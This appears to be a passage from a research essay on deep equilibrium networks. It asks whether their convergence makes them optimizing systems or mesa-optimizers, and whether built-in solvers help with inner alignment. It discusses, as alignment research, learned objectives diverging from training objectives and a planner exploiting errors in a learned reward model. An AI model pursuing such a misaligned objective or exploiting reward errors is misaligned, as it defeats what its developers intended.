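The contraction assumption is also doubtful. Krishna and colleagues measured how much one step of the TRM can stretch a small disturbance, and found a factor above 1 at every state they examined and about 27 at solved states. Those states can still be stable, because later steps can remove an error that one step stretches, as in the stacked two-layer network. In the attention version of the TRM, even the fastest-growing disturbance died out within 16 steps. But the inequality requires every step to contract in every direction, so it doesn't apply to these models as it stands. It might hold for many steps taken together or for another measure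 of distance.

Low residuals can't be compared across models. Movahedi and colleagues trained two versions of their network that normalized the state in different places. Both reached similar residuals, below the stopping tolerance, but one kept gaining accuracy for almost twice as many layers as the other.

Having an energy function doesn't guarantee that a network's fixed points are correct answers. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, trained an equilibrium network that solves 99.3% of a set of hard Sudokus by lowering an energy, taking more steps on harder puzzles. The energy is half the sum of the squared differences between each unit's value and the value the network predicts for it. It is zero whenever every unit's value matches its prediction, even if the resulting grid is wrong.

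A low residual is good evidence of a correct answer when the two have gone together for the same model on similar problems. Most of this evidence comes from puzzles that are unusually favourable because each has only one solution. Mazes in an older dataset often have several shortest paths, but only one is listed as correct, so training penalizes the model for settling on another that is just as short. Huang and colleagues found that on those mazes, more iterations left accuracy flat or slightly lower, and training stayed unstable even after extensive tuning. They created Maze-Unique to remove the ambiguity.

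A Sudoku grid is also easy to check against the rules without using the residual. The residual would be more useful where no such check exists, as in most uses of language, but there it is only weakly linked to correctness. Huginn, the looped language model that settles on nearly every token, predicted only 62% of next tokens correctly in tests by Olszowiec and colleagues. No model could predict every token, since text often allows several continuations, but Huginn settled almost as often when its prediction was wrong as when it was right.

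## Does built-in convergence make a network literally an optimizing system?

A DEQ that reliably converges to a wrong answer can still be an optimizing system under the definition in Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), which doesn't require the answer to be correct. The definition in the paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" classifies many of the same networks differently. Neither definition is standard. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, the field has no accepted formal definition, and people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it.

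### Two definitions

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a configuration in a target set from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. The system must keep tending toward the same target set even when something disturbs it.

The essay's first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from an estimate $y = 1$ and takes small gradient steps on $(y^2 - 2)^2$:

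$$y \leftarrow y - 0.001 \cdot 4y\,(y^2 - 2).$$

If someone uses a debugger to overwrite $y$ with any value between 0 and 15 while the program is running, the later steps all change, but the program still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin, which is too broad. If $y$ is set to −3, it converges to −1.414, and if it is set to 25, it goes to −37, then 170, and then diverges to infinity.

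A ball rolling into a valley is also an optimizing system, and so is a tree, which keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch. A satellite isn't one, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. A capped bottle of water isn't one either, because the cap keeps the water molecules inside but nothing would bring one back if it were outside.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, also exclude the bottle cap, but their reason is that it runs no algorithm. They define an optimizer by its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A system qualifies if it internally searches a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

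Training is an optimizer in this sense, since gradient descent searches through possible weights for a network with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the loss (or reward) the base objective. If training produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to compare candidates is its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

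The programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ. Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully find the furniture. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want.

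### A DEQ, clause by clause

We can apply Flint's definition to a DEQ by holding the weights and input fixed and using plain iteration as the solver. The configuration is then the hidden state, and the target set contains the fixed point $z^*$.

The map $\tanh(0.5z + 1)$ meets every clause of the definition of an optimizing system. Its state is one number, its target is 0.895, and its basin is the whole number line because the map is a contraction. It also recovers from disturbances. If we add 10 when the state reaches 0.894, the next three states are 1.000, 0.905 and 0.896.

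The map $\tanh(2z + 0.3)$ has two attractors, which the definition allows because the state only has to approach some member of the target set. If the state is resting at 0.978 and we subtract 1, it returns to 0.978. If we subtract 1.5, it crosses the boundary at −0.311 and settles at −0.908, the spurious attractor. This counts as recovery if the target set contains both attractors. If the target set contains only 0.978, the basin shrinks to the states above −0.311, and subtracting 1.5 moves the state outside it.

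The solver is also part of the system. With $w = 2$ and $x = 0$, the fixed point at 0 attracts Newton's method but not plain iteration, so it belongs to the target set only under Newton's method. With $w = -2$, plain iteration alternates between two states that can also form a target set, so an iteration that never reaches the DEQ's output can still be an optimizing system. Broyden's method and Anderson acceleration also keep a record of earlier steps, which is part of the configuration. If a disturbance changes the state but not the record, the next step can be badly wrong.

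The iteration corrects errors in the network's internal state, but it doesn't undo changes to the input or to the world outside the network. If $x$ changes from 1 to −1 in the first example, the fixed point moves from 0.895 to −0.895 and the state follows it, while the input stays at −1. Similarly, if someone paints over part of a photograph, an image-classifying DEQ settles at the fixed point for the altered photograph.

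We could also treat the input as part of the configuration. The system then moves from any pair $(z, x)$ to $(z^*(x), x)$, so the target set is a curve of solved pairs. The system recovers from a perturbation to $z$, but a perturbation to $x$ moves it to another point on the curve. Flint explicitly allows systems that recover in some directions and not in others, such as a ball in a valley.

Changing the weights also moves the target. With $x = 1$, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves it to 0.913, and setting $w = -2$ stops plain iteration from converging. Gradient descent corrects such changes to the weights during training, but nothing corrects them afterward. Training is therefore an optimizing system of its own, with the weights as its configuration and low-loss weights as its target set.

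Flint would object to treating the hidden state as the whole configuration. He recommends describing the entire physical computer, to avoid confusing the thing being changed with the system that changes it. The target set then contains every arrangement of the machine in which the right memory cells hold $z^*$, and the basin contains every arrangement in which a working computer is running the solver with the right weights. Described this way, a DEQ resembles Flint's example of a robot that moves a vase, with the hidden state as the vase and the weights and solver as the robot. The robot can cope with someone moving the vase, but a tiny change to its own memory can disable it or give it a new goal.

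Some DEQs are literally optimizing systems. Winston and Kolter's networks are the clearest case, because each has one fixed point and solvers that provably reach it from any starting state. Ordinary DEQs have no such guarantee, so whether one qualifies has to be measured for its particular weights, inputs and solver. The most direct test is to disturb the state deliberately. Equilibrium Reasoners come close to this, because their training adds a little noise to every update.

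Even a network that qualifies as an optimizing system does so only while its solver is running. Once the solver has stopped, it no longer corrects changes to the state, so overwriting the state changes the output.

### One pass through distinct layers

Flint's example of an AI system that isn't an optimizing system is a feedforward network that identifies faces. The earlier two-layer example is consistent with this, because its forward pass didn't correct a disturbance to the first layer's output.

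That feedforward network can also absorb some disturbances. Its second layer computes $\max(0, 5a - 4)$, which is zero whenever $a$ is below 0.8. With $x = 0.2$, the first layer gives $a = 0.4$ and the output is 0. If we overwrite $a$ with 0.6, the output is still 0. Classifiers absorb many small disturbances in this way, because the top label's score usually exceeds the others by some margin. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, so a feedforward network might count as a very weak case. But it has a fixed number of layers, and they don't generally shrink errors. A contracting DEQ can shrink an error of any size as far as its solver's tolerance allows.

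A feedforward network can also be one part of an optimizing system. Suppose one controls a robot arm, receiving a new camera image every tenth of a second and choosing the next movement. If someone knocks the arm aside, the next image shows it in the wrong place and the network moves it back. The arm, camera and network together meet the definition, even though the network runs its layers only once per image. Replacing the network with a DEQ would add a second, much faster loop inside this control loop. The inner loop would correct errors in the hidden state, but it wouldn't by itself make the arm better at returning to its target.

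### Attractors and learning

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a review posted under the essay that the definition describes what dynamical systems theory already calls an attractor. She adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance will approach the target by definition.

She is right about a single push to the state, but repeated pushes can keep it away from the target forever. If a contraction halves the error at each step and each step also adds a push of up to 0.1, the state is only guaranteed to end up within 0.2 of the fixed point. Changes to the weights aren't covered either, unless the weights are part of the configuration. But the essay says that its concept is very close to that of a system with attractors, so this part of the dispute is mostly about novelty. Calling a DEQ an "optimizing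 system" therefore lets us predict nothing that we couldn't already predict from its attractors and basins.

Kosoy's other objection is more serious. She thinks an agent combines optimization with learning, so it can steer any of a class of worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we leave learning out, she argues, the risks from "optimization" include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different solutions.

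A DEQ also handles a class of cases, one for each input. But it receives the input directly, so it has nothing to discover by acting, and its weights stay fixed while it solves for the fixed point. A DEQ could learn within a task if it had a memory and a stream of observations, but so could many networks that don't solve for one.

Kosoy also asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes in Flint's sense without being an agent, since the essay's only non-agent example is a tree. An image-classifying DEQ with a stable fixed point fully meets Flint's definition but takes no actions. It also supports Kosoy's larger point, because nobody would consider an image classifier more dangerous just because its hidden state returns to that point after being perturbed.

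### Dummy dimensions

Another commenter on the essay points out that whether a system counts as an optimizing system depends on how we choose the configuration space. Take a program that stores one number and never changes it. Every state is a fixed point and none of them attracts, so the program isn't an optimizing system. Now add 100 spare numbers that the program resets to zero at each step. The system now moves to a line from anywhere in a 101-dimensional space, and it recovers from any disturbance to the spare numbers. Adding more spare numbers makes the basin as large as we like while the target set stays the same size. Any system can be made to qualify in this way.

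Flint's advice to describe the physical computer rules out imaginary dimensions, but a real computer also stores many values that don't affect the result. Before a feedforward network runs its fifth layer, the memory reserved for that layer's output can contain anything, because the layer will overwrite it. If the configuration is the state of the whole machine, even the face recogniser reaches the same result from very many starting states.

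A stricter test could count only disturbances to values that the computation goes on to use. The square-root program passes, because overwriting its estimate changes every later step but not the answer. The spare numbers fail because the program never reads them. The update map $f(z; x) = h(x)$ also fails, because it looks up an answer in a table and ignores the state. The face recogniser mostly fails too, since it rarely corrects the values it does read. A DEQ with a stable fixed point passes, because each step reads the disturbed state and the disturbance still dies out.

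This only partly fixes the problem, because the spare numbers could halve at each step instead of resetting to zero. The program would then read each of them, and disturbances would still die out. The commenter suggests preferring the simplest configuration space, but concedes that the answer would still depend on what the observer finds simple.

The objection does rule out using basin size as a measure of strength. A DEQ with a million hidden numbers has a far larger basin than one with a thousand, even if both give the same answers.

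### The map that halves a number

The definition looks too broad even without spare dimensions. Applying the map $z \to 0.5z$ repeatedly takes 8 to 4, 2, 1 and on toward 0. Its only target is 0, its basin is the whole number line, and it returns toward 0 after any perturbation. Each step also depends on the current state, so the map passes the stricter test too.

If the map takes an input, we can even choose its target. The map $z \to 0.5z + x$ settles at $2x$, so it slowly doubles $x$. Flint calls the ability to change a system's target with a tiny intervention retargetability, and suggests it may be linked to the idea of an agent. Here, retargeting the system just means changing $x$, like entering a different number into a calculator.

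*Defining optimization* accepts this consequence. Dovetail counts systems with attractors as optimizers but considers agents the more interesting ones. Flint similarly places systems on a scale of robustness, based on how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome. A rolling ball is at the weak end, and a robot that carries the ball over barriers is further along. A DEQ can recover from a push to any of a million hidden numbers, but these pushes are all one kind of disturbance. It can't get around a barrier that its update map doesn't already handle.

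That reply is reasonable, but it greatly weakens the conclusion that a DEQ is an optimizing system. A trained DEQ differs from the halving map because training determined where its fixed points lie, but training also determines the outputs of any other trained network.

### Optimization without time

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes the opposite complaint, that Flint's definition leaves out things that clearly are optimization. The definition requires a system that moves from one state to another, but an optimization problem, such as finding the $y$ that minimizes a function, doesn't involve time. Wentworth's example is a program that takes a convex function, differentiates it symbolically, and uses algebra to solve for the point where the slope is zero. The program finds the minimum without starting from a rough estimate and improving it.

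This applies directly to DEQs, because an equation defines their output and the equation doesn't mention a path. When the update map is linear, $z = Wz + x$, a program can skip the iteration and compute

$$z^* = (I - W)^{-1} x.$$

For the spiral, this gives $(0.8, 0.4)$ immediately. The network recovers if something disturbs its state during iteration, but the formula has no intermediate state to disturb. The weights and outputs are the same in both cases, so whether the network is an optimizing system depends on how someone runs it, not on the function it computes.

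One commenter answers Wentworth by treating the computer's initial memory as the starting point, since even the algebraic program moves the machine from one arrangement to another. But every program does this, and the reply defends the definition only by counting the overwritten memory that the dummy-dimension objection depends on.

It seems better to accept that the definition covers only one kind of optimization, correction over time. OptNet clearly shows the other kind when its quadratic program has only equality constraints. The program then reduces to a single system of linear equations, which standard elimination solves without successive guesses. The layer produces an output that exactly minimizes a learned objective, without converging on it through repeated steps.

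Wentworth also warns that an iterative procedure often solves only a subproblem. For example, a program that applies the quadratic formula might compute the square root by repeatedly improving a guess. That inner loop is an optimizing system whose target is a square root, but the program's purpose is to find the roots of an equation. Similarly, the solver in a language-model DEQ works toward a state that the update map leaves unchanged, while the network's purpose is to predict the next word. Finding that state exactly wouldn't guarantee good predictions.

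### Does the solver search?

The definition of Hubinger and colleagues requires a search, and a DEQ's solver does look like one, since it tries one state after another.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) gives a way to check this impression by dividing optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try any candidate and get feedback on its quality. Earlier trials don't change the quality of later candidates, and only the final choice matters. A controller, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, gets a single path through the world, and every step counts. Demski reads the 2019 definition as covering only selection. He doubts that this is obviously right, since it leaves out systems such as plants, which pursue complicated ends without comparing options.

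By these criteria a DEQ's solver is a selection process. It can evaluate the residual at any state, the residual at a state doesn't depend on which states the solver tried before, and nobody uses the intermediate states. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) uses "search" slightly more narrowly, to mean evaluating several candidates and returning the best. A process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. The paper gives gradient descent as a central example of search and a thermostat as a central counter-example.

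Solvers differ on this narrower test. Plain iteration never compares two states. It follows the update map and uses the residual only to decide when to stop, so it is closer to a thermostat than to a search. Some DEQ solvers track every state they visit and return the one with the smallest residual. An Equilibrium Reasoner that starts from 128 random states and keeps the run with the smallest residual is clearly searching.

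### What the search is for

A DEQ's search also has an explicit criterion. The program computes $f(z; x) - z$ at every step and searches for a $z$ that makes it zero. Taken literally, the 2019 definition therefore covers any DEQ whose solver compares states, even one with random weights.

But the criterion is only self-consistency, which the designer specified. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what training optimizes a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for. Training optimizes a language-model DEQ to predict words, while its solver optimizes for a small residual and would do the same if training had rewarded wrong predictions.

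The criterion is partly learned, because it contains $f$, which training determines. The location of the fixed point is therefore learned too, but this doesn't give the network anything like a goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap maximizes some objective, such as one that gives 1 for behaving exactly as the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. For a DEQ with a unique fixed point, the squared residual is close to being that objective, because it is zero for the state that the network outputs and positive for every other state. The solver really computes the residual, whereas the bottle cap's objective exists only on paper, but under both objectives a system scores best by doing what it already does.

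Hubinger and colleagues ultimately worry about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. Their 2019 definition rests on the assumption that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. An ordinary DEQ is evidence that search isn't sufficient, because however thoroughly it searches, it is looking only for a state that its own update leaves unchanged.

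Some architectures, however, supply an energy, as in a single-layer OptEq or the networks of Scellier and Bengio. Their state moves downhill on this energy, a learned function that ranks all the states. OptNet goes further by storing a learned quadratic program and passing it to a solver.

Reading the code isn't always enough to tell whether such a network is minimizing something learned. The spiral and its symmetric counterpart both ran $z \leftarrow Wz + x$ and differed only in the sign of one weight, but only the symmetric network descended an energy. To be certain, one has to inspect the weights or build in the symmetry.

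Energy-based networks raise a difficulty with the words "explicitly represented". They follow the slope of the energy without ever computing the energy itself. One commenter on the 2019 definition gives a similar case, a single line of code that repeats

$$y \leftarrow y\,\big(1.5 - \tfrac12 x y^2\big).$$

With $x = 4$ and a start at 0.4, this gives 0.472, 0.498 and then almost exactly 0.5, which is $1/\sqrt{x}$. The line is a step of Newton's method toward a $y$ with $1/y^2 = x$, but no part of the program measures how far $1/y^2$ is from $x$. The commenter proposes requiring only that someone could work out the objective fairly directly from the update rule, without running the process to the end. The energy of a single-layer OptEq meets this requirement because a short formula gives it from the weights. The distance to $z^*$ does not, because we can't write it down until we have solved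 the network.

### A designed search with a learned objective

Mesa-optimization, as Hubinger and colleagues defined it in 2019, occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. In a DEQ or an OptNet, the solver comes from the designer, not from training. Their paper discusses two comparable systems. TreeQN chooses actions using a tree search over learned representations of the environment, and Universal Planning Networks run gradient descent as part of their computation. They call TreeQN an optimizer "by design" and describe the optimization in Universal Planning Networks as built in. They use both to illustrate the kind of optimization a network could in principle learn on its own.

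An energy-based network also has a designed search and a learned objective. Whether it counts as a mesa-optimizer depends partly on the definition, but the inner alignment problem still applies because it concerns the learned objective. In the networks of Scellier and Bengio, the cost $C$ is the base objective, and the energy $E$ is what the state minimizes when the network makes a prediction. Training moves the minima of $E$ toward states with low $C$ on the training examples, but nothing in the definition of $E$ ensures that its minima have low $C$ on other inputs.

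A network could also be a mesa-optimizer for reasons unrelated to its solver. Training might produce weights that search within the update map or across many iterations, for example by comparing plans for a robot. Convergence doesn't rule this out, because a wide enough DEQ can reproduce any feedforward network, including one that has learned to plan. Convergence isn't evidence of such a search either, since the halving map converges without any search.

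### Which description fits which network

The middle column applies Flint's definition to the hidden state while the network runs on a fixed input. The last column lists the objective built into the architecture and doesn't cover any search that the trained weights might implement.

| Network | Optimizing system? | Objective supplied by the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, one pass | No, or very weakly | None |
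| Looped model | Only if disturbances to its state die out | None |
| Ordinary DEQ | If the solver reaches the same target from many starts | Self-consistency |
| Monotone operator network | Yes, with a suitable solver | Self-consistency; an energy only if the weights happen to be symmetric |
| Single-layer OptEq, or the networks of Scellier and Bengio | Yes, near each stable minimum | A learned energy |
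| OptNet | Yes with an iterative solver, no with a direct one | A learned program, stored explicitly |

A looped model has no entry in the last column because it runs its block a set number of times without testing the result. A looped model that uses the residual to decide when to stop, as the Fixed-Point Reasoners do, belongs in the row for ordinary DEQs.

The same weights can also belong in different rows. An Attractor Model belongs with the DEQs when its solver runs and with the feedforward networks when the solver is removed, even though equilibrium internalization keeps its predictions nearly the same.

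## Does building the optimization in help with inner alignment?

Inner alignment is hard partly because engineers don't specify the mesa-objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coding the optimization might help. Engineers would supply the search algorithm, and the learned part would supply only the objective. Training might then be less likely to produce a separate search process, and engineers might be able to write or train the objective directly.

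### The incentive argument

The first benefit depends on why training would favour search at all. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training has $P$ bits to spend on a task with $N$ different cases, each of which needs its own policy. It can tune responses in advance, but then it has to divide its bits among all the cases. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search that supplies $x$ bits in whichever case comes up. Each case then gets

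$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

For example, if $P = 10{,}000$, $N = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$, tuning alone gives each case 100 bits. The best mixture of tuning and learned search gives each case 125 bits, 50 of them from search. With only 10 cases, the best mixture gets 5 bits from search, which raises the total per case from 1,000 bits to only 1,002.5. Varied tasks therefore favour search. A bias toward simple solutions also favours it, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.

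Hubinger and colleagues then say that stronger built-in optimization leaves less for learned optimization to do, but this doesn't follow from their formula alone. If a built-in solver adds 40 bits to every case, the total is 140 without a learned search and 165 with one, so the same 50-bit search is still the best choice. The incentive to learn a search disappears only if extra bits stop being useful. If performance stops improving at 130 bits, for example, the solver reaches that limit without a learned search, while the best learned search without the solver reaches only 125.

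The argument therefore holds only if the solver does nearly all the useful searching. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of Monte Carlo tree search, a strong search method that explores possible sequences of moves in games such as chess and Go. Even for this method, they say only that it might reduce the benefit of a learned search.

If searching at run time makes networks more competitive, engineers should already be building search in on purpose. The researcher known as davidad surveyed the literature for signs that this is practical and found about a dozen examples up to early 2022. One was a DEQ for reconstructing images. In another, a 110-million-parameter language model with an optimization layer on top slightly outperformed a 340-million-parameter model without one. In 2019, some people had taken the apparent lack of such work as evidence against the theory that training would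 favour search.

A search for examples can show that people use an approach, but not how it compares with the alternatives. Many of the examples come from fields such as robotics and power supply, where engineers know enough about the problem to write much of the optimization themselves.

If run-time search helps, training also favors networks that learn it. To davidad, this is a reason to build the search in deliberately, because people can better understand and control an optimizer they engineered. The argument assumes that the engineered search performs as well as a learned one, since otherwise training would still favor learning one. But davidad cautions that hard-coding search doesn't rule out learned optimization and would speed up unsafe AI as well as safe AI, and isn't confident enough to recommend working on it.

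### Training the objective directly

Engineers could train the objective directly by combining a powerful built-in planner with a model trained to predict reward. Ordinary training rewards a network whenever its actions turn out well, even if its objective is wrong. Training a reward model penalizes wrong predictions, even those that would have led to good actions. Engineers could also inspect the reward model separately from the planner, for example by checking what reward it predicts for a red chair.

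But if every door in the training mazes is red, the reward model might still learn to reward red things. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding the search doesn't guarantee alignment, because the training data don't fully determine what the learned objective will reward in other situations.

### Optimizing a DEQ's input

In 2021, Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues, in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, built an explicit objective into a DEQ. They wanted to find the input $x$ whose fixed point $z^*$ minimizes a chosen loss $\ell(z^*, y)$, where $y$ is a target such as an image to reproduce. The usual method finds the fixed point, solves the backward equation for the gradient, moves $x$ a little, and starts again. They update all three unknowns together:

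$$\begin{aligned} z &\leftarrow f(z; x) \\ \mu &\leftarrow J^\top \mu + \left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \\ x &\leftarrow x - \alpha \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \mu \end{aligned}$$

The second line is the backward equation of an ordinary DEQ, and $\alpha$ is a step size. When $z$, $\mu$ and $x$ all stop changing, $z$ is a fixed point and the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is zero. The triple $(z, \mu, x)$ is therefore the state of a larger DEQ, whose fixed point satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing $\ell$ subject to $z = f(z; x)$, with $\mu$ as the multipliers.

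Combining an optimizer with a network that converges reliably doesn't guarantee that the combination will converge. For example, the map $f(z; x) = 0.5z + x$ converges to $2x$, so if the loss is $\tfrac12(z - 3)^2$, the best input is 1.5. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.05$, the joint iteration converges, but it takes about 70 steps to cut the error a thousandfold, compared with 10 for the map alone. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it diverges, although the usual method converges quickly with the same step size.

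The real systems also needed more iterations, often 50 to 100, compared with 10 to 20 for ordinary DEQs. They still saved time because each iteration takes little compute. Optimizing the input of an image generator for 40 iterations took 0.86 seconds, compared with 7.66 seconds for 40 steps of the usual method.

The designers write the loss and the optimizer, but training determines the update map and the output layer that turns $z$ into an image. In an image-repair experiment, Gurumurthy and colleagues hid a 20-by-20-pixel square in 64-by-64-pixel photographs of faces. At run time, the system minimizes its error on the visible pixels only. Many images can match those pixels, and all of them score equally well on the objective, so whether the system fills the hole with plausible facial features depends on what the network learned from complete photographs.

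The built-in optimizer also did worse than an ordinary network in this experiment. Its median score was 16.9 decibels, compared with 17.9 for a standard autoencoder (higher is better). It was about half a decibel worse on two noise-removal tasks. These losses are small, but davidad's argument assumes there are none.

Gurumurthy and colleagues also used the joint method to attack image classifiers, searching for a small change to each image that maximized the classifier's error. On CIFAR-10, this cut the accuracy of a normally trained DEQ from 78% to about 4%. When they trained the classifier on such altered images, it scored 38% under attack and 56% on ordinary images.

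This shows that a learned function can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still have errors nearby that an optimizer can find. It isn't a case of misalignment, because the optimizer was supposed to cause errors here. But a planner that maximizes a learned reward model could exploit such errors without anyone intending it to.

### A robot controller inside the fixed point

Gurumurthy, Nguyen and colleagues, in *DEQ-MPC* (2025), apply a similar idea to robots. Model predictive control, the MPC of the title, plans a few steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan, and then plans again from the robot's new position. Here a neural network proposes waypoints $q_t$, and a solver looks for robot states $s_t$ and motor commands $u_t$ that minimize

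$$\sum_t \|s_t - q_t\|^2 + \|u_t\|^2,$$

where each term also has a fixed weighting. The plan has to obey the robot's physics, the limits on its motors and a minimum distance from each obstacle.

Earlier systems ran the network once and passed its waypoints to the solver. DEQ-MPC alternates between the network and the solver. In each round, the network revises the waypoints based on the latest plan, and the solver takes two steps toward a plan that follows them. After training, the waypoints and the plan stopped changing within six rounds.

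Engineers write the cost function, the physics, the constraints and the solver. The network learns where to put the waypoints and, when obstacles move, to predict where the obstacles will go next. It learns by imitating an expert policy trained with reinforcement learning to fly a drone to a target point. The cost function doesn't include that target and only rewards staying close to the waypoints with little effort, so if the network puts them in the wrong part of the room, the solver will plan a smooth flight there.

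Even correct waypoints may be hard to interpret. The training loss compares the planned states, not the waypoints, with the expert's states. Suppose the plan is a single number $p$, the waypoint is $q$ and the cost is $(p - q)^2 + p^2$. The solver then chooses $p = q/2$, so if the expert goes to 1, the network has to learn to put the waypoint at 2. Training therefore selects the waypoint for its effect on the solver, not for how accurately it describes the destination. This loses the advantage of training a reward model on its own predictions.

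The alternation doesn't necessarily minimize the written cost either. Gurumurthy and colleagues first write the combined system as one minimization problem, with the network's output as a constraint. But the solver holds the waypoints fixed while it plans, even though the network will move them in response. In the one-number example, suppose the network sets $q = 1 + 0.5p$. The alternation settles at $p = 2/3$, where the cost is 0.89, but at $p = 0.4$ the cost would be 0.80. As in the spiral, each part is at its best given the other, but the pair does not minimize the shared cost. The 2021 system avoids this because $\mu$ accounts for how a change in the input moves the fixed point.

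For safety, the hand-written constraints are the strongest part of the design, because they apply wherever the network puts the waypoints. They still depend on an accurate physics model, on a solver that runs long enough to satisfy them and, for moving obstacles, on the network's predictions. Gurumurthy and colleagues tested four controllers on a small real drone with 40 virtual obstacles, flying each one three times. All four included a solver with constraints, yet three of them failed one flight each. The fourth, a version of DEQ-MPC whose network was itself a DEQ, had no failures, but three flights are too few to show that it is safer.

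In simulation, DEQ-MPC generally outperformed the controllers that ran the network only once. Its prediction error also kept falling as the training data grew, while networks without a solver stopped improving. Robot control may therefore be a field where davidad's condition holds and the built-in optimizer improves performance.

### What the built-in solver leaves open

These arguments offer little support for a plain DEQ. Its designer requires the state to settle at a fixed point but doesn't choose which one, and its solver searches only for a self-consistent state, not for a good move or plan.

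A plain DEQ might even make a learned search more likely, because it shares weights and can save intermediate results and compute for longer. Hubinger and colleagues expect both features to favour compact algorithms such as search.

An OptNet layer fits the proposal better, because its solver minimizes an objective that engineers can read from the weights. But Wentworth warns that aligning the optimizers for subproblems may not align the whole system. Programs that compute eigenvalues, for example, often solve a series of small optimization problems, while the procedure that connects them doesn't look like iterative optimization at all. Wentworth thinks a lot of reasoning works this way. In DEQ-MPC, the subproblem is following waypoints, and its objective is completely explicit, but the network that places the waypoints determines the destination.

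That network could also learn its own search. To place good waypoints, it might compare several routes internally before passing one to the solver. The solver would then handle the next few steps of the flight, while a learned objective that nobody wrote determined the route. A built-in planner that covered the whole route would reduce the need for a learned search, but engineers would then have to write or train an objective for the whole task.

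Neither the two systems nor davidad's survey tests whether built-in optimization makes learned search less likely. Such tests are difficult because, as Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019, networks are hard to interpret and "optimizer" has no precise general definition. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by looking only for planning in mazes. They would train two groups of networks with the same learned components and amount of computation. One group would have a working path planner, and the other would have a planner that received a scrambled map and so produced useless output.

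The researchers would then look inside the learned components for signals that represent positions several moves ahead. If the network uses such a signal to plan, changing it should change the network's next move. They would also need to confirm that this method detects planning in a network known to plan. If the incentive claim is right, networks with a working built-in planner should show less learned planning, and the difference should grow as the built-in planner gets stronger. Based on the bit-counting example, learned planning should persist wherever the built-in planner leaves room for better performance.
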